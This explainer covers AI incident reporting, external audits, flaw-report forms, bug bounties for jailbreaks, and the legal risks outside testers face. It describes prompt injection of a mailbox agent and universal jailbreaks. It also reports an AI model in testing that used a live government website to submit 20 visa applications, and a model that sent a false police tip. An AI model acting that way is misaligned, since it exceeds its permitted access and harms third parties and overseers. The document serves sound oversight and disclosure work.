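# Incident reporting channels and external audit access for AI systems

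## What is reported, what is audited, and who is involved

AI incident reporting means passing information about failures and weaknesses in AI systems to people who can act on it. In an external AI audit, an independent party examines a developer's systems, practices or safety claims, often with access to non-public information. Industries such as aviation and finance have relied on similar arrangements for decades, but in AI they are recent and uneven. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user has.

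An incident report describes something a person has already noticed, whereas an auditor starts from a claim or a standard and checks whether it is met. Both require terms for what can go wrong, which people in the field do not yet use consistently.

### Flaws and incidents

A flaw is a property of an AI system that could cause harm or break the system's stated policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a poison whenever the request is written in verse has a flaw even if nobody ever makes such a request. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to compromise a system's security or safeguards, as with this chatbot's response to verse. A tendency to give bad mental-health advice is also a flaw, but it can cause harm without an attacker.

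An incident is a specific event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how a hazard in an AI system becomes a "situation" when it is exposed to an outside environment, and then results in either a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim call both outcomes "incidents", but many others do not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from submissions, includes alleged harm and "near harm". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts only events that led to harm, and statutes tend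 to cover even narrower categories. The same near miss can therefore appear in one collection and not another, so their totals may not be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues also note that no definition has settled whether one model failing in the same way for a thousand users counts as one incident or a thousand.

Most of the disagreement is about near-misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues for collecting them because repeated close calls can reveal a recurring weakness that a single accident may not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that near-misses can matter for safety but wants companies to share them voluntarily, because it expects overly broad mandatory triggers to discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

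### Target or source

Computer security has a mature vocabulary for incidents, in which someone attacks a system. AI systems can be attacked in this way, but they can also cause harm themselves, and the responses to these two kinds of incident differ.

At a workshop in May 2026, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes the AI as the "object" of the first category, which covers model theft, poisoned training data and hostile inputs. The AI is the "subject" of the second, which covers harm from misuse, such as a model helping a criminal, or from malfunction, such as a model inventing facts or encouraging a user's delusions.

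Five months later NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps defend US networks, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. It defines a narrower event, the control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A control incident does not have to harm outsiders.

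In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident, a system or some information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without anyone directing it to. But an agent may also cause a control incident without a break-in, for example by making an unauthorised payment, moving machinery it should have left alone or writing to strangers.

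The "SI agents" and "SI control incidents" in the guidance are AI agents and AI control incidents. In late September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term by the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. The term therefore includes systems that are not superintelligent in the usual technical sense, which is a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Usage remains mixed. California's governor has told state agencies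 to keep writing "artificial intelligence", while NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses the new term for the May workshop on "AI incident management".

### Three cases at the boundaries

Suppose a hobbyist finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and does nothing with the answer except read it. The weakness is a flaw and, since others can exploit it, also a vulnerability. The session counts as an incident under a broad definition, because the model crossed a limit, but not under the OECD's, because nobody was harmed. The classification matters little, because the prompt will still work and the developer needs the prompt and the model version either way. The session was not a control incident, since a person directed the model. If someone later uses the same prompt to plan a crime, that is an incident under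 any definition, but it is hard to place in just one of Raunak and Cihon's two categories, because the hostile input looks like an attack on the AI and the crime looks like misuse of it.

Suppose an agent with access to its user's mailbox reads a web page where an attacker has planted text telling it to forward the user's messages, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The leak is an incident, and the vulnerability is that the agent follows instructions it finds on web pages. If a filter had stopped the outgoing mail, the event would have been a near-miss. The US guidance treats actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

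The wording leaves some cases unclear. If an agent mistakes an old notice on a harmless page for an order, neither an adversary nor the operator has directed it, so a serious breach that followed would seem to qualify as a control incident. An agent might also start by following an attacker's instruction and then go well beyond it. To classify such cases, an investigator needs logs of what the agent read before it acted, and usually only the developer or the company running the agent has them.

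The last case is real. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's live website and sent that in instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. None went through, and the department said its systems were never compromised. Nobody had attacked the model or told it to use the live site. The case closely fits the definition of a control incident, including the provision that the limits may be "implicit", which matters if no one had thought to write down that the real website was off limits. A regime that counts only realised harm might well exclude it. The underlying flaw, the model's willingness to use a real target when the practice one is missing, remains until someone fixes it.

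### Who can see what

The people involved differ in what they can observe and in what they can change.

| Actor | What they can usually see | What they can fix or force |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | Training, internal tests, logs of its own services | The model, its safeguards, the decision to release it |
| Host: stores, distributes or runs models made by others | Uploads, downloads, use of its computers | Removal of a model, limits on access, warnings to users |
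| Deployer: builds a model into its own product or work | Behaviour inside that product, customers' complaints | The agent's permissions, added filters, the choice of model |
| Affected third party: suffers the effects without having chosen the system | The damage itself, often not its cause | Its own defences |
| Outside tester: examines a system without being employed or engaged by its developer | Outputs of public products, and the model itself where the developer has released it | Nothing directly; can report or publish |
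| Employee | Internal results, decisions, shortcuts | Whatever the job allows; otherwise can only raise the matter |
| Auditor | What the terms of the audit open up | Nothing directly; can issue findings and recommendations |
| Regulator | What companies, the law and complainants bring to it | Whatever the law allows, such as orders or penalties |

People who see the damage often can't trace or repair it. In another episode that Hoefer recounts, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. For more than two months, the police had the tip and Anthropic had the means to trace it, but neither had connected the tip to the model.

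Sidhu and colleagues conclude more generally that no single actor sees all the signs of harm, because these are spread across developers, cloud providers, partner companies and application makers. They cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Production incidents presumably include ordinary service faults, so the figure is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour in particular. It does show that a company with good monitoring still needs people to report problems.

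Aviation gives a rough idea of what extra reporting channels add. Wei and Heim discuss a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source of 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that also came from other sources.

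The term "third-party" has no consistent meaning in this literature. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call evaluators "third-party" only if they have no contract with the company, and call contracted researchers "second-party". Brundage and colleagues call auditors "third-party" even though they work under agreed terms. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak and such an auditor can therefore both be called "third-party", although their access and legal position have little in common.

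### Why reports and audits need each other

A problem reaches a reporting channel only if somebody notices it, recognises it as a problem and decides to report it. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. A channel may therefore receive no reports because nothing is wrong, because nobody looked, or because those who looked were afraid of a lawsuit.

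Auditors can search for problems without waiting for a complaint, including in places the public never reaches. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the company as a whole, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale. The visa applications support this view, because the model was being tested inside the company, where no outside tester could have probed it. There is some evidence that early testing helps. Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States whose tests before release found safety issues that developers then addressed.

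Auditors depend on what the company discloses. At the higher levels of assurance, according to Brundage and colleagues, the hard part is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process, which they call the completeness problem. An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Wei and Heim add that scrutiny before release, however good, may not prevent every incident, because new capabilities can be discovered after deployment and severe accidents become likely over time in any sufficiently complex system.

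Incident reports help with both weaknesses of audits. They keep arriving after an audit ends, and a serious one is a reason to bring the auditor back. Brundage and colleagues list significant incidents among the events that should trigger a fresh review. Some reports also come from people the company does not control. An outsider's complaint about an AI agent missing from the documents given to the auditor shows the auditor that those documents are incomplete. Audits also help reporting, because an auditor who can read the reports can check whether the company acted on them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up channels for receiving reports and to partner with independent auditors before anything goes wrong.

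Many of these practices come from other fields. Software security contributed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and agrees how long to wait before publishing, as well as cash rewards for finders and the hiring of friendly attackers. Aviation contributed blame-free investigation of near-misses, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) traces to the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the separation of airlines, regulators and accident investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Financial audit shows that outsiders can read a company's secrets and publish a conclusion others rely on. Brundage and colleagues also take warnings from it, citing auditors' failure to stop catastrophic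 frauds at Enron and Wirecard and a lasting "expectations gap" between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more modest job auditors do. These practices do not fit AI exactly. An ordinary software bug can often be reproduced on demand, whereas a model may misbehave on one attempt in fifty, so Longpre and Appel want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

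## How a developer receives flaw reports from outsiders

Suppose an outside tester asks a company's chatbot the same question about a common painkiller 200 times, and 7 of the answers recommend a dangerous dose. This is a flaw but hardly a vulnerability, since an attacker gains nothing from it. The tester has to find someone at the company who accepts such reports, then describe the flaw well enough for a stranger to reproduce it. The company then has to acknowledge the report, reproduce the flaw, judge how severe it is, fix it, reply to the tester and settle what the tester may publish.

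A company can help outsiders find flaws by stating what they may test and giving them a place to test it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, gives the people it accepts free access to a version of the model with the same safeguards as the live one. Without clear permission, some testers hold back because they fear a lawsuit or a ban.

### Finding an address that accepts the flaw

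In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and it isn't obvious which one to use for reporting, say, a model's bad answer about painkillers. People post many jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them to developers.

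The best evidence on how common such channels are comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They studied 264 vendors whose products depend substantially on AI, taken from lists that the market research firm Gartner publishes in nine product categories. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the standard file where websites post security contacts, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no channel at 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. Companies that train models did much better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

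A reporting address is of little use if the company rejects the kind of flaw the tester has found. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the relevant text into 422 passages and had two people classify 100 of them independently, with strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect). They counted how often vendors accepted or excluded reports of each type of flaw. Vendors accepted reports of unauthorised access to data all 9 times it came up, model extraction (copying a model by querying it) 9 times out of 10, and prompt injection 10 times out of 14. They accepted reports of jailbreaking only 3 times out of 11 and hallucination 1 time out of 7. The painkiller answer would probably count as a hallucination or as harmful output. Vendors accepted reports of harmful output 10 times and excluded them 12 times.

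The same study compared these policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in the sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. At 41%, content safety is the largest group of incidents but not a majority, although Piao and colleagues write that it accounts for "most" public incidents. The database also relies on news coverage, which favours misinformation over quietly repaired security flaws, but the mismatch between incidents and policies is still wide enough to matter. The 5% figure understates how many companies accept such reports in some form, because eight vendors, including OpenAI, excluded AI issues from their formal programmes but offered another form or email address for them.

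*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a poster from June 2026, repeats the main results of the paper, which first appeared in September 2025. It gives the same sample of 264 vendors and 168 policies, and the same shares with a channel (64%) and with a mention of AI (18%). The paper's abstract gives the comparison set as 260 academic articles, but its methods section and the poster give 359. The study tracked policy changes only up to August 2025, so the poster is not a new measurement and does not cover programmes that opened in 2026.

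### What the report should contain

The standard flaw report that Longpre and Appel describe comes from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors. It borrows heavily from software security. The form fills in some fields automatically and leaves others optional. Its main contents would look like this for the painkiller flaw:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's name, the model and its version |
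| Timestamps | When the tester ran the 200 tries |
| Description | Some answers recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact question, the settings, and a new chat for each try |
| Policy violated | The company's rule on medical advice |
| Tags for setting priorities | Health; no attacker needed; affects ordinary users |
| Frequency | 7 harmful answers in 200 tries |

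Many reporting forms leave out details that developers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model's version and mode, whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and the country, since laws differ. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The people who receive reports also said it is critical to know whether the tester has published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the 12 systems include this question. The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE.

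A few reports need a warning before the tester attaches evidence. If an image model produces sexual material involving children, possessing or sending that material may be a crime, so a good form does not accept the file and directs the tester to the proper authority.

### Why one example is not enough

A single screenshot shows that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, but not whether it does so once in ten tries or once in a hundred thousand, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

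The tester's observed rate is 7/200, or 3.5%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula that copes well with rare events, gives a plausible range. With $\hat p = 0.035$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which works out at about 1.7% to 7.0%. If a million people asked the question, the best guess would be 35,000 dangerous answers, and the range would run from roughly 17,000 to 70,000.

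The company can also use the rate to decide how many times to repeat the question. At 3.5%, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 49% chance of seeing no bad answers and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer would need 85 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, or about 175 if the true rate is at the bottom of the range. After a fix, 200 tries with no bad answers would be good evidence that the rate had fallen below about 1.5%, but would not show that the flaw was gone.

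The interval reflects only random variation. It is valid only if the tries were independent and the model didn't change, and it applies only to this wording of the question. If the tester tried a hundred questions and reported the worst, the tester should say so in the report, because 3.5% would be higher than the chatbot's error rate on medical questions in general.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source web form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working demo in July 2026. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site explains where to report the material and stops. Otherwise, the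 first two answers determine which questions follow. Our tester would answer no to all three and get a "hazard" form, without the questions about attackers.

The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It suggests company policies that the flaw may violate and organisations that may want the report. The tester can download the report without the site storing a copy, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The report is in a structured format that the recipient's software can sort automatically. The main attraction is being able to send one report to everyone affected, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the demo produces a file and a list of recipients, and the tester has to send the file.

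Longpre and colleagues designed the form after surveying the 12 systems and consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Testers wanted a short form and recipients a detailed one, so few fields are compulsory. The consultations also led the designers to make contact details optional and to ask separately about harm to individuals and to society, because a slightly misleading answer may matter little to one person but a lot when millions receive it.

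In the user sessions, security researchers used early prototypes of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. Some terms were ambiguous, and the researchers could not answer "unknown" or explain the files they uploaded. The designers fixed these problems. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker handling than existing forms, which they list as future work. The sessions are evidence that the form is usable, but whether flaws get fixed depends mostly on the companies that receive the reports.

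### From acknowledgement to fix

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests). His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply, although the company's bounty rules list the address he emailed as the contact for model issues. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, but received no acknowledgement and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

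A useful acknowledgement gives the tester a reference number, a person to contact and a date for the next reply. Piao and colleagues found some commitment on response times in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't. The promises ranged from a fixed 90 days to a reply "as soon as possible".

To reproduce the flaw, the company needs the model version that the tester used. A session identifier helps staff find the original conversation in the logs. If the company has updated the model since, a run of good answers could mean that the update fixed the flaw, that it made the flaw rarer, or that the flaw happened not to appear in those tests. When a deployer receives a report, the fault may lie in a model that another company trained. Piao and colleagues recommend that deployers either forward such reports or state publicly whose model they use.

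The company then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is compared with everything else in the queue. Companies usually grade reports about their own models, often by criteria that testers can't see. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, despite FAR.AI's contacts with them, developers dispute the severity of findings and decide on their own when to make repairs. A developer that advertises how well its safeguards held up has an obvious reason to grade a successful jailbreak low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

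Agreed criteria are beginning to appear for one type of flaw, jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates them from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Graders consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The combined score sets a minimum level, which graders may raise. However, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a security hole in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but it rates 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

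Under the draft scale, a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points for discoverability. That makes sense as a measure of risk, but a company that based its payments on the scale would pay discreet testers less. The scale also doesn't apply to the painkiller flaw, which involves no attacker.

Some companies doubt that they can fix such flaws. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone bugs that it can repair directly, and Google's that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These positions are fairly close, because a developer can make a flaw rarer without removing it. Retraining the chatbot or adding a filter for doses might cut the rate from 3.5% to 0.1%, which would be well worth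 doing. A good reply to the tester would give the rate before and after the change and invite a retest.

### Bounties for security and for safety

Bounties suit conventional security bugs. For example, a tester shows that one customer can read another's data, the company fixes the bug, and the first person to report it gets the money. Companies have extended bounties to AI without much difficulty. Piao and colleagues found that, of 33 bounties with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine generally paid more, and four paid less.

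Safety flaws are harder to price. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", where a useful feature lacks protection against misuse and the company may not want to remove it. The leading developers have responded with separate programmes whose terms differ sharply:

| Programme | What it covers | Highest payment | What the tester may disclose |
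|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security exploits, such as data theft or harmful actions by an AI product; no jailbreaks | $30,000 | Route to publication |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls; no general jailbreaks | $7,500 | Same basic rules as its security bounty, which has a route to publication |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks; accepted applicants only | $50,000 | Findings stay under a non-disclosure agreement |
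| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats; accepted applicants only | $35,000 | Only the programme's existence and their own part in it, unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks; open to anyone | None | The finding, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

Particle News reports that Google pays at most a $20,000 base award plus bonuses for quality and novelty. The programme that OpenAI opened in March 2026 pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's biology bounty is more demanding. In the GPT-5.5 round, a single prompt had to get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July,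 OpenAI made the biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

None of these programmes clearly covers the painkiller flaw. OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest, since it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite remedy (OpenAI, 2026). At Google or Anthropic, the tester would probably have to use an ordinary feedback channel.

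When someone reports an attack that hijacks a user's agent through planted text, OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time. This keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some serious flaws. Planted text that worked on 3.5% of agents would still hijack about 350 of every 10,000 that read it. A lower threshold with a minimum number of tries would filter out flukes just as well.

### Floods of reports and published jailbreaks

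Developers have reason to worry about receiving too many reports. Anyone can change a few words in a jailbreak and submit it as new, and security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that such near-copies could overwhelm a reporting system. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that one reason the company excludes jailbreaks is that it pays only the first person to report a bug and can't easily tell which jailbreaks are the same. A tool like FLARE-AI could add to the problem by letting someone send a poor report to dozens of organisations at once.

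The researchers who raised the problem suggested software that groups reports by meaning rather than by exact match. Asking for steps to reproduce the flaw and the number of attempts would also filter out many weak reports. However, AI can now help write a convincing form, and Piao and colleagues found only two vendors with rules on automated testing or AI-written reports. It is unknown how well any of this would work at scale. But Google's difficulty is mainly deciding whom to pay, and a company can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. Near-copies also have some value, because a jailbreak that ten people find independently is easy to discover and should be rated more severe.

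A more serious objection to publication is that anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. If the jailbreak gives access to instructions for a biological weapon, even a short delay is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they object to confidentiality agreements that never expire. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks even after the company has fixed them, and it is unclear whether someone bound by such an agreement may warn another developer whose system has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, with exceptions to confidentiality for telling governments and other affected developers.

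The harm from publishing a flaw depends on whether the fix fully removes it. Publishing a software flaw after it has been patched does little harm to users who have installed the patch. If a developer has only made a jailbreak less reliable, the published method may help someone find a variant that works. That risk is a good reason to withhold the method for longer than software companies would, but not to conceal that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long the repair took, since none of this helps an attacker much. Permanent secrecy also harms safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, and that some skilled testers may already be staying away because of the agreements.

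Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can do without a blanket ban. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, after a reported jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Biology may still justify stricter terms, because leaked knowledge can't be made safe again. There is very little reason to keep the painkiller flaw secret, since publishing it would not help attackers and would warn people not to trust the chatbot on doses.

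### A federal flaw database

The U.S. Congress is considering a national collection point for these reports. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives on June 18, would direct NIST to develop a voluntary reporting programme. According to the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would consult CISA, and the bill supports common definitions, technical standards and a national database.

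A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 20, lists terms that need definitions, including "hazards", "failure modes", "misuse" and "incidents". The text covers both safety and security flaws, so the painkiller report could qualify. An earlier, narrower House bill would have added AI systems to the government's existing database of software vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. The same committee approved that bill by voice vote, but it did not become law.

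The new House bill is still a proposal, and the committee's summary records no vote on it. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a related bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents and risks. If the House bill passed, testers would have one recognised place to send a report and a common vocabulary for writing it. The programme would be voluntary, so a developer could still leave the report unanswered.

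## Legal risk and legal protection for outside testers

People who test an AI system without permission are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued or prosecuted. Developers have banned several testers, but legal cases against good-faith testers are hard to find. The law is still unclear enough to deter people who can't afford a lawyer. The best protections cover only security research.

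A test for bias can involve most of these risks. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image generator sexualises women of some ethnic groups more than others. The researcher uses a script to submit 2,000 prompts, some of them worded to get past the content filter. The company suspends the account, so the researcher opens another. One of the images appears to show a child. The researcher then repeats the test on a rival service and publishes the results.

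### Terms of service and bans

A developer's terms of service are a contract, so the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks them and could in principle sue. Goldman's *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* describes a paper reporting that in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* points out that some terms prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can deter testers if companies interpret these bans broadly. A researcher's script might break such a rule even if every prompt were harmless.

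The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the best-documented bans of outside testers. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, twice banned Reid Southen while he was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that people who try to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action. Other researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main jailbreak study, partly because repeated attempts got accounts suspended. Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, also reports a ban for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

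The Copyright Office also found many studies of services from OpenAI, Google and other companies that reported no such trouble. Bans are therefore not automatic, but published studies are a biased sample because researchers who lose access early or never start usually have nothing to publish. It is also unclear what damages a developer could win from a tester who broke its terms but caused no loss.

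### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies that suffer enough loss can also sue under it. The Act clearly covers breaking into a developer's servers, but the case that it covers typing an unwelcome prompt into a public chatbot is much weaker.

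In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using information they are allowed to obtain for an improper purpose. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can set the limits of authorisation. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. concluded that researchers would not violate the Act if they broke job sites' terms by creating fake profiles to test for discrimination. The first part of the image test looks similar to what those researchers planned.

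Opening a second account after a ban is riskier. In 2016 a federal appeals court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A developer could argue that a ban notice has the same effect as Facebook's written demand.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some AI research techniques may still create liability under the CFAA, but it doesn't name anyone a company or prosecutor has pursued for using them. The closest example may be OpenAI accusing the *New York Times* of "hacking" its model after the newspaper sued it for copyright infringement. The Copyright Office calls that allegation vague.

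In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Such research means testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Research on discrimination, toxic content or false answers may fall outside the policy. For example, a generator's tendency to sexualise some women more than others is unlikely to count as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it when it launched its own framework in January 2026.

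Another part of the policy does help bias researchers. The department said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking a website's terms, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still bring charges under their own laws.

### Section 1201 and the request for an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already protects security research.

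In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academics and the advocacy group Hacking Policy Council, widened the request to "trustworthiness" research on harmful or undesirable outputs. Opponents replied that the wording could cover Blu-ray players and that an exemption would be premature.

The Librarian denied the request in October 2024, but for reasons that mostly favour testers. The Register concluded that section 1201 does not apply to the common techniques:

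- **New accounts.** A login controls access, so cracking one could break the law. But a banned tester who registers again supplies valid credentials and does not bypass the login. Most district courts that have considered similar conduct agree.
- **Rate limits.** A limit on the number of requests does not require a user to supply anything in order to gain access. Waiting longer between requests is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it.
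- **Content filters.** A nearly endless variety of prompts can pass a filter, so it does not effectively control access to a work. Nothing in the evidence showed that a system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.

Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Register of Copyrights also found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own services, so an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts.

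The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed in part. According to the Federal Register (2024), NTIA thought that section 1201 would not apply to most of the activities but that certain prompts might violate it. It also believed academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work. The Register of Copyrights gave weight to the lack of any concrete example of a section 1201 threat.

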